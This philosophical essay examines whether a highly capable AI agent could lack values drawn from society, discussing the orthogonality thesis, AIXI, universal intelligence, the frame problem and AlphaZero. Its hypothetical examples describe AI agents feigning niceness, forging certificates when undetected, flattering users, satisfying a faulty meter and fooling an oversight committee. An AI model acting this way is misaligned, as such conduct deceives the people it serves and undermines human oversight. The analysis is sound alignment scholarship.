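# Whether a highly capable artificial agent could lack values derived from society

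## What it would mean for a capable agent to lack values derived from society

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on its goals. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether such a system could be extremely capable and yet care about nothing that human society values. Some hold that it could. Others think that ability, thought or achievement depends so closely on other people that such an agent could not exist, would not be produced by any likely method, or would not accomplish much. These objections need different replies. Some of the confusion arises because people use "capable agent" and "social values" to mean several things at once.

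### Agents, goals and training

Policy documents tend to describe agents by how much they do without supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans, carries out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or handing work to other agents.

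Capability comes in degrees. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. A broader measure is more useful for the question of social values, namely how well an agent achieves its aims across many kinds of task. This is roughly what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) means by "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will*. He uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and takes no stand on whether an agent with that skill is rational in some richer sense. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, prefers the word "efficiency" and keeps "intelligence" only because it is established. "Capability" is plainer, and it partly avoids the objection made by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial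 Intelligence*, that "intelligence" already implies a judgement about which behaviour is desirable.

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a materials laboratory, and the AI's only final goal is a battery that stores more energy per kilogram. To achieve this, it depends on suppliers for nickel and lithium salts, and on human staff to assemble test cells and fix the furnace. It also depends on outside reviewers, who determine whether its measurements are believed, and on buyers, whose money funds next year's work.

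A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. Bostrom has a homely example, the tax return. People reliably file one, because not filing brings trouble, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. For the laboratory AI everything except energy density is a tax return: the nickel, the goodwill of the staff, even its own continued operation. (To say that such a system "cares about" something need not imply feelings. It means that the thing is among its final goals.)

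Armstrong offers an informal test, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If the nickel supplier goes bankrupt, the best chemist resigns and the budget halves, and the laboratory still ends up making denser cells, then the AI is probably aiming for denser cells. The test does not settle whether that goal is final. An AI that pursued density only because its managers had asked for it would also pass, until they asked for something else. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that present language models are like this, because their goals come from users' prompts and any goal they form along the way serves one that a user supplied. The laboratory AI is stipulated to be different. If its managers told it to switch to solar panels, the battery would remain its goal, whatever it did in response.

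Engineers usually train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them line by line. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text. Training strengthens the connections that produced a guess if the guess resembles the writer's next word, and weakens them if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model tries something, a reward function scores it, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. People can supply the score by rating the model's answers, or a program can compute it, for instance by checking a mathematical proof. For the laboratory, the obvious reward function is a meter reading in watt-hours per kilogram.

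An agent's reward function, which is used to train it, is distinct from its final goal, which is whatever the agent goes on to pursue. Bengio and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises wrongly to new data. An AI rewarded for high readings on a battery meter might come to pursue high readings, so a faulty meter would serve its goal as well as a better battery. So nobody can infer an agent's values from its score alone. An agent trained with a reward function that never mentions people may still have values about people, especially if it first learned from human text.

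### Origin, content and knowledge

Heylighen defines values broadly as systematic preferences, meaning criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. A preference for sustainably made goods counts, and so would a preference for tidy code. When people ask whether an AI has "social" values, they may be asking where its values came from, what they are about, or only whether it knows what other people approve of, and the answers to these questions can differ for the same agent.

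A value is society-derived when an agent has it because of what a society taught it, showed it or rewarded in it. This definition concerns only the value's origin, so the value need not be about other people. For example, a cabinetmaker who was taught as an apprentice to despise visible screws might hide them even at the back of a cupboard that nobody will open.

A value can also concern others without coming from society. Bostrom imagines an intelligent alien from a social species, with loyalty to its group, resentment of free-riders and perhaps a concern for its reputation. Those motives are about others, but none of them come from human society, and if evolution produced them, they may not have been taught at all. A more familiar example is animals' care for their offspring, which Heylighen traces to natural selection. Values about others can also be unkind, as spite is.

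An agent that lacks society's values could still understand them. A confidence trickster knows what trust is and what earns it, and uses that knowledge to deceive people. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose only final goal is paperclips. It could predict with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about goodness without being motivated by any of it. It might also pretend to be nice for as long as that led to more paperclips.

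People high in psychopathy are the usual candidates for humans who know society's values without caring about them. *Rational, emotional, or both?* gives one explanation of their moral choices, on which they can tell right from wrong but lack sufficient motivation to act accordingly. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers considered a set of moral dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found the action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy understood social norms as well as everyone else, we would expect psychopathy to affect only the personal answers. The results suggest instead that they differ both in their understanding of what society accepts and in their personal standards. The human case therefore gives some support to the idea of knowing without caring, but it is not a clear example, and it is unclear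 how much a fact about human psychology should count when the agent is a machine.

The laboratory AI's target, energy density, is society-derived in one sense, because the engineers who chose it belong to a society and chose it because people want lighter cars and phones that last longer. But in that sense every artefact has society-derived goals, so an asocial agent is impossible by definition, and the label does not help predict whether the AI would mind poisoning a river. The term is more useful if it covers only values that people in a society themselves hold and that the agent took up from them. Energy density does not qualify, because hardly anyone values it for its own sake, and the engineers gave the AI the target without their reasons for wanting it.

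### Asocial and antisocial agents

An asocial agent is an agent with no society-derived values among its final goals. It may know those values and comply with them when that is useful. Psychologists use the word differently, for people who have little desire for company. The laboratory AI could spend all day talking to suppliers by phone and still be asocial as defined here.

An antisocial agent violates or opposes social norms, wherever its goals come from. A man who kills for his family's honour is antisocial in the eyes of the law, even though his motive plainly comes from society. The laboratory AI has no such motive, yet it may break no norms. As long as fraud is more likely to lose it a furnace than to gain it one, it pays its invoices, credits the technicians and reports the cells that failed. Yudkowsky makes the related point that if the paperclip agent took a person apart for raw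 material, it would not be disagreeing with that person about the value of human life, because that value never entered its calculations.

"Misalignment", a common term in AI safety, is different from lacking values derived from society. Bengio and colleagues use it for an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A chatbot that learned from human ratings to value approval, and that flatters its users into bad decisions, is misaligned in this sense even though its value came from society. An asocial agent under well-designed incentives might operate for years without any visible conflict.

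Suppose a rival laboratory were run by an AI that came out of training with honest reporting as a final goal alongside the battery. In an ordinary week, an inspector might be unable to tell the two laboratories apart. But if a forged test certificate would bring in a large order at negligible risk of detection, the rival AI would still have a reason to refuse, while the asocial AI would have none, because it valued honesty only as a means to the battery. Armstrong similarly remarks that an AI skilled in cooperation would drop it once cooperation no longer served its purpose. Suppliers, staff, reviewers and buyers all figure in the asocial AI's plans, sometimes prominently, but only as conditions for getting the battery made. It doesn't otherwise care how they fare or what they think of it.

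### Four claims

Describing such an agent is one thing and expecting to meet one is another. Four claims are in play, and they get bolder:

1. An asocial capable agent is conceivable; the description hides no contradiction.
2. Someone could build one.
3. The training methods that developers are likely to use would produce one.
4. It would stay asocial as it grew more capable.

Arguments for one of these claims are easily mistaken for arguments for another. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, rules out almost no final goal in principle. This is a claim about possibility, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal. Yudkowsky likewise presents the thesis as a claim about which designs are possible, and so leaves open what a researcher would want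 to build. Armstrong distinguishes whether such agents could exist in theory from whether humans could build them, and grants that real teams, with their own methods and aims, will probably concentrate on a narrow part of the range of possible goals. He also declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely as an agent changes over time. These arguments do not establish claim 3, and claim 4 needs a separate argument.

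*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers blur these differences and reports two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply that intelligence and final goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one, which is a much stronger claim than that odd combinations are possible. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility, though by then an early commenter had called the statistical reading clearly false. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but the logical point doesn't depend on them, since showing that something is possible establishes almost nothing about how likely it is.

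*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, criticizes the step to claim 4. It concedes that strange minds are possible and that a machine could model human morality perfectly without adopting it. But it disputes the assumption that a thin goal left over from training would survive while the agent reflected on itself, improved itself and competed with others. It predicts that the agent would drift towards pursuing intelligence for its own sake, not necessarily towards kindness. If that is right, the laboratory AI might lose interest in batteries but would still lack the society-derived values that claim 4 concerns, since an agent can change its goals a good deal without acquiring any.

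Claim 4 does not strictly depend on claim 3 either. An asocial agent could be stable even if it arose through an unlikely accident in training, or because someone wanted one. But anyone who forecasts that highly capable AI systems will be asocial normally needs both claims.

Arguments differ in which of the four claims they affect. If thought itself required membership in a community, the laboratory AI would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and all four claims would fail. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values from text along with human knowledge. If so, this counts against claim 3 for systems that start from such text, but does not affect claim 1. The laboratory's need for suppliers and staff bears on claims 2 and 4, because it could limit how capable an asocial agent becomes, but only if the agent cannot meet that need by treating people well for reasons of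 its own.

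## The argument that any goal can be joined to any level of ability

The usual argument that a capable agent could lack society's values begins with an eighteenth-century account of human motivation.

### Reason and desire

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argues that reason alone never produces an action. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and without some such want the total would not move him to do anything. Reasoning about causes and effects likewise does not move a person who is indifferent to both. Hume adds that reason alone cannot resist a desire, because that would take an opposing impulse, which reason cannot produce. He therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions".

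Hume argues that a desire can be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not work. In both cases the fault lies in the judgement, not the desire. A person who makes neither mistake could, without being unreasonable, prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, or accept their own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort. Hume counts benevolence and kindness to children among the "calm" passions, which cause so little agitation that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. If he is right, an agent could lack these passions without having made any error in reasoning.

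Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies a narrower version of this idea to machines. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, an agent might hold that belief and also have a standing desire strong enough to override it. It might also plan brilliantly without ever acquiring the belief. Or its workings might be so alien that nothing in them corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it steers reliably towards some outcome.

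Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom needs only the point that such a man could be an excellent planner, who would presumably book all his dental work for Tuesdays. (Whether "intelligence" is the right word for what this man has is a separate dispute, which comes up again with the question of whether capable agents reason their way to better goals.)

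### Exchanging the goal

Yudkowsky explains how a machine's ability could be separate from its goals. An agent can work out how many paperclips each policy would produce, and which would produce the most, without considering what anyone ought to do, because these are questions of fact. A preference, however, is an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, and an agent cannot find that ordering by studying the physical world more closely. This suggests a design with two parts, one that predicts what each plan would lead to and one that ranks the results.

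Suppose the laboratory AI is considering three plans. Its predictor estimates each plan's gain in energy density and its benefit to people, both on arbitrary scales.

| Plan | Density gain | Benefit to people | Score by density alone | Score by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Given the same predictions, an agent that ranks by density alone picks plan A, while an agent that ranks by the sum picks plan B. The agent that picks A correctly predicts the harm of −5 but doesn't use that figure in its ranking.

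In intermediate cases, the agent scores each plan by its density gain plus *w* times its benefit to people. Plan A scores highest if *w* is below 1/3, plan B if it is between 1/3 and 2.5, and plan C if it is above 2.5. Raising this one number takes the agent from near-indifference to people to something like devotion, though the number has no bearing on how batteries or rivers behave.

New facts can also change the choice. If plan A would provoke an inspection that cut its density gain to 5, the density-only agent would switch to plan B without caring any more about people than before. This is Hume's point that actions vary with reasoning while the impulse behind them stays the same. An outsider who sees the laboratory choose plan B therefore learns little about which ranking it uses.

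The example assumes that the predictor fills in both columns whichever ranking it serves. An agent with limited time must choose which predictions to make, and one that ranks by density has no reason to estimate benefits to people except where they affect density. Yudkowsky grants that choosing which experiments to run also seems to require an ordering. His answer is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. A battery-maximiser has reason to study both chemistry and people because knowledge of both helps it make batteries, so it does not need to value curiosity for its own sake. This answer assumes that the agent can tell which knowledge will be useful, and one computational objection is that it could not do so without inherited values.

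### Measuring ability without choosing a goal

It would help to have a definition of ability that mentions no particular goal. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, took the common core to be an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

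$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, received and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each thing the agent might observe next and each reward that might come with it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples two coins land in each round, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a reward.
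- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ would collect on average in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
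- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum over all the environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

If there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other would score 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. The real sum has infinitely many terms and can't be computed exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in every case. The measure still gives sensible comparisons. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and a crude learner that only records which actions have led to reward scores higher.

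Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The objection matters for comparing agents, since other weights could change their ranking. It matters less for this argument, because new weights would be as neutral about goals as the old ones unless someone built moral worth into them.

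Two simulated laboratories might differ only in that one rewards an agent for producing cells that store more energy, while the other rewards it for producing cells that poison whoever handles them. If the laboratories' shortest descriptions are equally long, the formula counts success in either the same. It includes how much reward the agent collects and how complicated the environment is, but not whether the reward was worth collecting.

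Because of this neutrality, the measure favors agents that take whatever reward they receive as their goal. An agent with a firm final goal of not poisoning people would turn down reward in the second laboratory and lose points, although its predictions were perfect. The battery AI would also lose points if it kept making batteries in an environment that rewarded poetry. Legg and Hutter describe the goal of a reward-seeking agent as fixed in a narrow sense, because it is always to get reward, and flexible in a broad sense, because the environment determines what earns reward. They concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but for convenience they treat that system as part of the environment. A high score therefore shows that an agent can serve many goals, but not which goal it would serve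 if nobody were giving it rewards.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years before the measure. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about its surroundings, and gives simpler ones more credence by the same $2^{-K(\mu)}$ rule. After each observation, it shifts credence towards the hypotheses that predicted it. It then calculates the expected reward of each available action across every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because it relies on $K$, and the calculation over possible futures would be infeasible anyway. It remains a reference point in the field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, treats this kind of "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

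AIXI is strictly asocial. Its only final goal is reward, nobody raised it, and it represents people only as regularities in its observations. Because AIXI is exactly defined, it is hard to argue that the idea of a capable asocial agent is contradictory, at least if "capable" means good at getting results. Someone who thinks that real thought requires a community can still deny that AIXI thinks.

### Armstrong's three steps

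Armstrong tries to extend the argument from such idealised agents to ones that people could build. He argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. He also argues that if humans could build a human-level AI, they could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything.

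He supports the claim about existence by pairing any measurable goal with a reward signal and giving the signal to AIXI, which will pursue it as well as any agent can. Because AIXI is physically impossible, he adds a thought experiment in which an AIXI-like being with some goal designs an agent that serves that goal and fits inside the real world. Any agent it designs this way can exist.

The argument has two weak points. The first is AIXI's performance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results showing that this depends on the credences AIXI starts with. With a bad set, it can follow a mediocre policy forever, as long as that policy yields tolerable rewards. Adding some deliberate exploration eases this problem, and the problem doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so it does little to weaken Armstrong's argument.

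The other weak point is more serious. The imagined designer would produce the best battery-seeking agent that physics allows, but that agent may not be very capable. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a version of this worry in comments on Yudkowsky's entry. He thought that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but that this tells us little about efficiency under real limits. Perhaps an agent has to devote a constant share of its effort to keeping its internal processes pointed at an external target, while one that simply wants to spread does not. Yudkowsky suggested a looser standard, on which the thesis holds if the paperclip agent could be, say, 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other with the same resources. Christiano still found Yudkowsky's 99% confidence far too high, though he would have accepted "very likely" for a standard of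 50%. He also estimated that if the productivity of two rival projects varies randomly by about a factor of two, a project that is 5% less productive still has roughly a 48% chance of coming out ahead. So even if the thesis fails on a strict reading, agents with odd goals could still be formidable.

Armstrong also argues that anyone who thinks some goal cannot be joined to great ability must believe, among other things, that a rich human society strongly motivated to achieve that goal could not do so. He says this runs counter to everything we know about human nature. This is persuasive about ability, since a society under threat could surely make huge numbers of batteries. But its members would still love their children and resent cheats while they did it. The example shows that a goal can be combined with great ability, but not that an agent could have both without any other values, which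 an asocial agent would require.

The same difficulty affects his arguments about human-level AI. Armstrong observes that human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he reasons that if a person has had a goal, engineers could build an AI with it. But all of those people grew up among others, and even the strangest had more than one motive. He then uses engineering tricks to extend the range of possible goals. Designers could reward a trait until it became extreme, or build an "anti-agent" that exists to thwart somebody else's plans. They could also combine a capable worker that cares most about its own survival with a simple monitor that punishes it unless some target is met. The worker would be like a man with a gun to his head, who will work hard at things he doesn't care about. This would probably work for targets that the monitor can measure. But the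 worker keeps its own motives, so if engineers had copied it from a human mind, the system would still contain society's values, even if the threat of punishment controlled what it did.

Armstrong's simplest case is an AI whose designers write its goal into the program as a separate component, a "utility function" that assigns a number to each outcome. They can then replace the goal as easily as the score column in the table. He admits that neural networks and humans have no such component, and that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. In an earlier draft posted online, Armstrong claimed that humans could build human-level AIs "with any goal". In the published version, he claims only that they could build them with an extremely broad spectrum of goals.

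He distinguishes two opposing views about superintelligence. Convergence is the view that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the weaker view that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. He argues against convergence by pointing out that a team with immoral aims would do everything it could to stop its AI from becoming moral. Convergence implies that all such teams would fail, even when they see the problem coming. He grants that this argument is weaker against incompleteness.

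His most interesting argument concerns an "Oracle", a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose an Oracle is attached to a human-level AI whose goal is to get batteries. The human-level AI asks the Oracle what would follow from each of its options and takes the one that leads to the most batteries. Together they form a superintelligent system that seeks batteries. This is the exchange of goals from the table, with a whole machine in place of each part. The conclusion is awkward to deny, because doing so seems to mean denying that askers with the wrong goals can get accurate answers.

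The pair's strength depends on whether the human-level AI or the Oracle thinks of the options. If the human-level AI asks only about its own plans, it will miss a better plan that only a superintelligence would think of, however accurate the Oracle's answers are. The Oracle could propose plans itself, but it would then have to search for good ones and would no longer just answer questions. Armstrong also suggests that a committee of human-level AIs could check a superintelligence's every action, but he acknowledges that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to fool any committee. His argument is therefore strongest for agents moderately above human level and becomes speculative beyond that.

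### Goals and designs that do not fit

Defenders of the thesis allow exceptions. Armstrong says it is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. He also excludes goals so complicated that they keep the agent from functioning well, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. Bostrom adds that a very simple system may lack the memory for complex motives.

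Yudkowsky excludes goals that specify a way of thinking as well as a result. His example is an agent that must make paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Such a goal cannot be swapped for another without changing the rest of the agent's mind, because it is partly about how that mind works. The argument also does not cover contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

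Some designs are hard to give even certain ordinary goals. Yudkowsky gives the example of AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. Its goals can only be functions of its own inputs, such as a reward signal, so engineers could not easily give it a goal about diamonds in the outside world. He does not think this refutes the thesis, which requires only that some design can have the goal.

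Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since loosened this restriction in theory. They replace AIXI's reward with any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions, and prove that a best policy still exists. ("Continuous" means, roughly, that events in the far future make little difference to the total.) This allows a much wider choice of goals, but utility still depends on what the agent does and perceives rather than directly on the state of the world, so a faulty meter could still satisfy the agent.

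Raising the energy density of batteries is a simple, external goal that doesn't specify how the agent should think, so the exceptions for self-reference, complexity and contradiction don't apply to it. Human values are far more complicated, and many people care about why a thing is done as well as whether it is done. Christiano remarked that if the thesis fails, "human values" are much more likely than paperclips to be a goal that capable agents couldn't have. He also gave significant probability to the possibility that only some goals, perhaps only those about an agent's own inputs, can remain stable in powerful systems. An AI that cared only about its inputs would be just as asocial as one that cared only about batteries. Exceptions to the thesis are therefore poor evidence that capable agents must share society's values.

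### Weak and strong readings

Yudkowsky distinguishes two strengths of the thesis. The weak form is that for any goal people could work out how to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, because wanting the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for the strong form of the orthogonality thesis by imagining aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. Humans could easily plan for that. They would remember to eat, do research where it helped, and produce a great many paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same plans, so it could do at least as well. In 2025 he and Nate Soares restated the argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book about the dangers of superintelligence,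 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family and doesn't stop halfway out of boredom. For every mind that can calculate how to make cubes for pay, they argue, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations directly drive its actions. That mind could pass a written ethics exam and remain unmoved by the answers. They conclude that it is "almost never that much harder" to pursue something for its own sake than to pursue it for the sake of something else.

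The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine would find cubes pointless and give them up. It is less decisive about how an agent learns to make the calculations. The cube-seller learned to talk, count and bargain from other people, and cared about some of them, long before any cubes were involved. Redirecting these skills to a new goal may be different from acquiring them with only that goal from the start. The argument covers the second case only if instrumental motives could lead an agent to learn everything that affection and curiosity led the cube-seller to learn as a child.

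### From "possible" to "to be expected"

Even the strong form is a claim about which agents are possible, though its wording makes this easy to forget. Bostrom describes intelligence and goals as axes along which agents can "freely vary", which sounds like a claim that the two are uncorrelated. Armstrong moves from saying that intelligent agents with almost any goal *can exist* to saying that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals. That second phrase may mean that few combinations are impossible, or that knowing an agent's intelligence tells you next to nothing about its goals. The first reading can be true without the second. American law, for example, puts few constraints on what parents name a child, but a teacher can still make a decent guess at the names in next year's class.

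Armstrong's choice of evidence encourages the stronger reading. He opens with a list of eminent scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian to murderous. His argument is about which agents are possible, so one immoral genius would have been enough to support it, but the list is about how intelligence and ethics go together in actual people.

The number of possible minds with a given property does not show how likely developers are to build one. Yudkowsky notes that if a million bits describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 candidates, so a claim that *some* mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. But developers do not pick designs at random. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 possible designs were asocial, but the one method anybody used nearly always produced one of the others. A forecast based on the count would then be wrong, even though the count was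 correct. Yudkowsky says that to a sceptic the argument from numbers supports only a very weak version of the thesis, since it would equally support minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. A reader who commented on his entry worried that people defend the thesis in a "true-but-useless" form and then apply it in a "useful-but-implausible" one.

The thesis has some practical use. If it is true, a developer who makes a mistake cannot count on the AI's intelligence to correct it, a lesson that both Yudkowsky and Armstrong draw. Intelligence would not guarantee good values, but the thesis does not establish how likely bad ones are.

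Any estimate of how likely an AI is to have a particular goal has to rest on facts about how people make AI systems. Bostrom claims that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, as many people imagined in 2012, but much less obvious if the system begins by learning to predict human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares state that the thesis implies nothing about how easy any goal is to instil, and that every method of growing an AI will favour some preferences over others. They argue separately that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which engineers train neural networks, favours complex, weird and unintended preferences. If they are wrong about training, a titanium-cube maximiser is still possible, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

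## Whether an agent can tell what matters without inherited values

A design in which one part predicts outcomes and another ranks them doesn't specify how the agent decides which predictions are worth making. Heylighen argues that no real agent could decide this if its intelligence were separate from its values, because it would have more possible actions than it could ever consider and no way to tell where to begin.

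### The frame problem

An agent that has $b$ options at each step and looks $d$ steps ahead faces $b^d$ possible sequences. In Heylighen's chess example, a player has about 30 moves to choose from at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Faster computers make little difference, because each extra turn of lookahead multiplies the work by 30.

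Chess has a list of legal moves, but if the laboratory AI tried to remove everything that might ever interrupt battery production, it would have no complete list to work from. Heylighen tries to list the obstacles for a paperclip factory, including hurricanes and nesting birds, and finds no end to them. Fixing one problem can also cause another, since metal beams keep out termites but rust. AI researchers call this the frame problem, because the agent has to put a frame around part of its situation and ignore the rest.

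According to Heylighen, animals cope because evolution has equipped them with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". These are inherited or learned preferences that lead an animal to reject a bad option before it does any harm, and so stand in for natural selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, without calculating its chance of being poisoned. Other selectors work at longer range, so a walker who sees a thorn bush goes round it before feeling any pain. In humans, selectors include concepts, learned associations and social norms, which rule out many possible actions before a person considers them.

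### From filters to many values

Heylighen's case against the single-goal agent can be set out in four steps:

1. No agent can evaluate all its options, so a capable agent must discard most of them unexamined.
2. Whatever discards them amounts to a preference for some options over others, which is a value.
3. The world presents too many kinds of situation for one measure to give guidance in all of them, so the agent needs many values, some of them in conflict.
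4. An agent with one overriding goal lacks these values, so it could not be very capable outside a small niche.

Society plays a role only in step 3, and only for some agents. Humans get some of their filters from the people around them, and language models get theirs from human text. But other filters, such as a dislike of bitter berries, don't come from society. So even if every step were sound, the argument would rule out agents for having a single goal, not for lacking values derived from society. It would allow an agent with two hundred final goals, none of them learned from people.

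Step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because Heylighen's broad definition of values covers rules of thumb as well as final goals. A lorry driver who always prefers the motorway need not value motorways for their own sake. An agent could likewise have thousands of filters and keep each one only because it served the same final goal. It would then have many values in Heylighen's sense but only one final goal, so step 4 would not follow.

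He could reply that the agent cannot find out which filters serve its goal. To check whether a rule of thumb leads to more batteries, it would have to trace the rule's consequences, and the explosion would start again. This is a good reply, but it commits him to predicting that an agent given only a final goal will fail to acquire useful filters.

### How AlphaZero learned its filters

Chess programs face the same explosion that Heylighen describes, and the best of them play far above human level with winning as their only goal. Older programs got their filters largely from people. Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, judged positions by features such as pawn structure and king safety that experts had chosen and partly tuned by hand. Its filters arguably came from chess-playing society, though its only goal was to win.

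Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed that inheritance. Their program, AlphaZero, began with the rules and a neural network whose settings were random. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the game's final result, $v$. Before each move the program runs a search, which tries out continuations and favours moves that have a high probability, lead to promising positions and have had few tries so far. The search yields a revised set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. AlphaZero plays both sides, and the finished game gives a result $z$ of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

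$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ is large when the network misjudged who would win. The middle term is large when the network's suggested moves differ from those the search preferred, and the last term, scaled by $c$, discourages large parameters. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from.

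If $\mathbf{p}$ leaves 3 plausible moves out of 30, sixty turns still produce $3^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$, sequences. With $v$, the search can stop after ten turns and estimate the outcome from there, which leaves only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. The real search follows good lines further than bad ones. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In a 100-game match between them, with a minute for each move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

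The prediction fails, at least for chess, because AlphaZero acquired its filters only from wins, draws and losses. These filters are preferences in the broad sense, but $v$ estimates how well AlphaZero will do at its one goal and doesn't compete with that goal.

Some of the filters resemble those that human players pass on to each other. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether a simple formula could use the network's internal activity to recover concepts such as the balance of material between the two sides. For many concepts, the formula did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. This shows that the information was present, but not that the network used it to choose moves. Apparently, any agent that plays enough games and tries to win can discover much of what people learned about chess over centuries.

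AlphaZero also found things that people had missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts that seemed to be absent from human games and taught them to four grandmasters, who became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would keep attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the program as having one terminal goal in every position and instrumental goals that vary with the context. This flexibility is contrary to Heylighen's expectation that a single-goal agent would be rigid.

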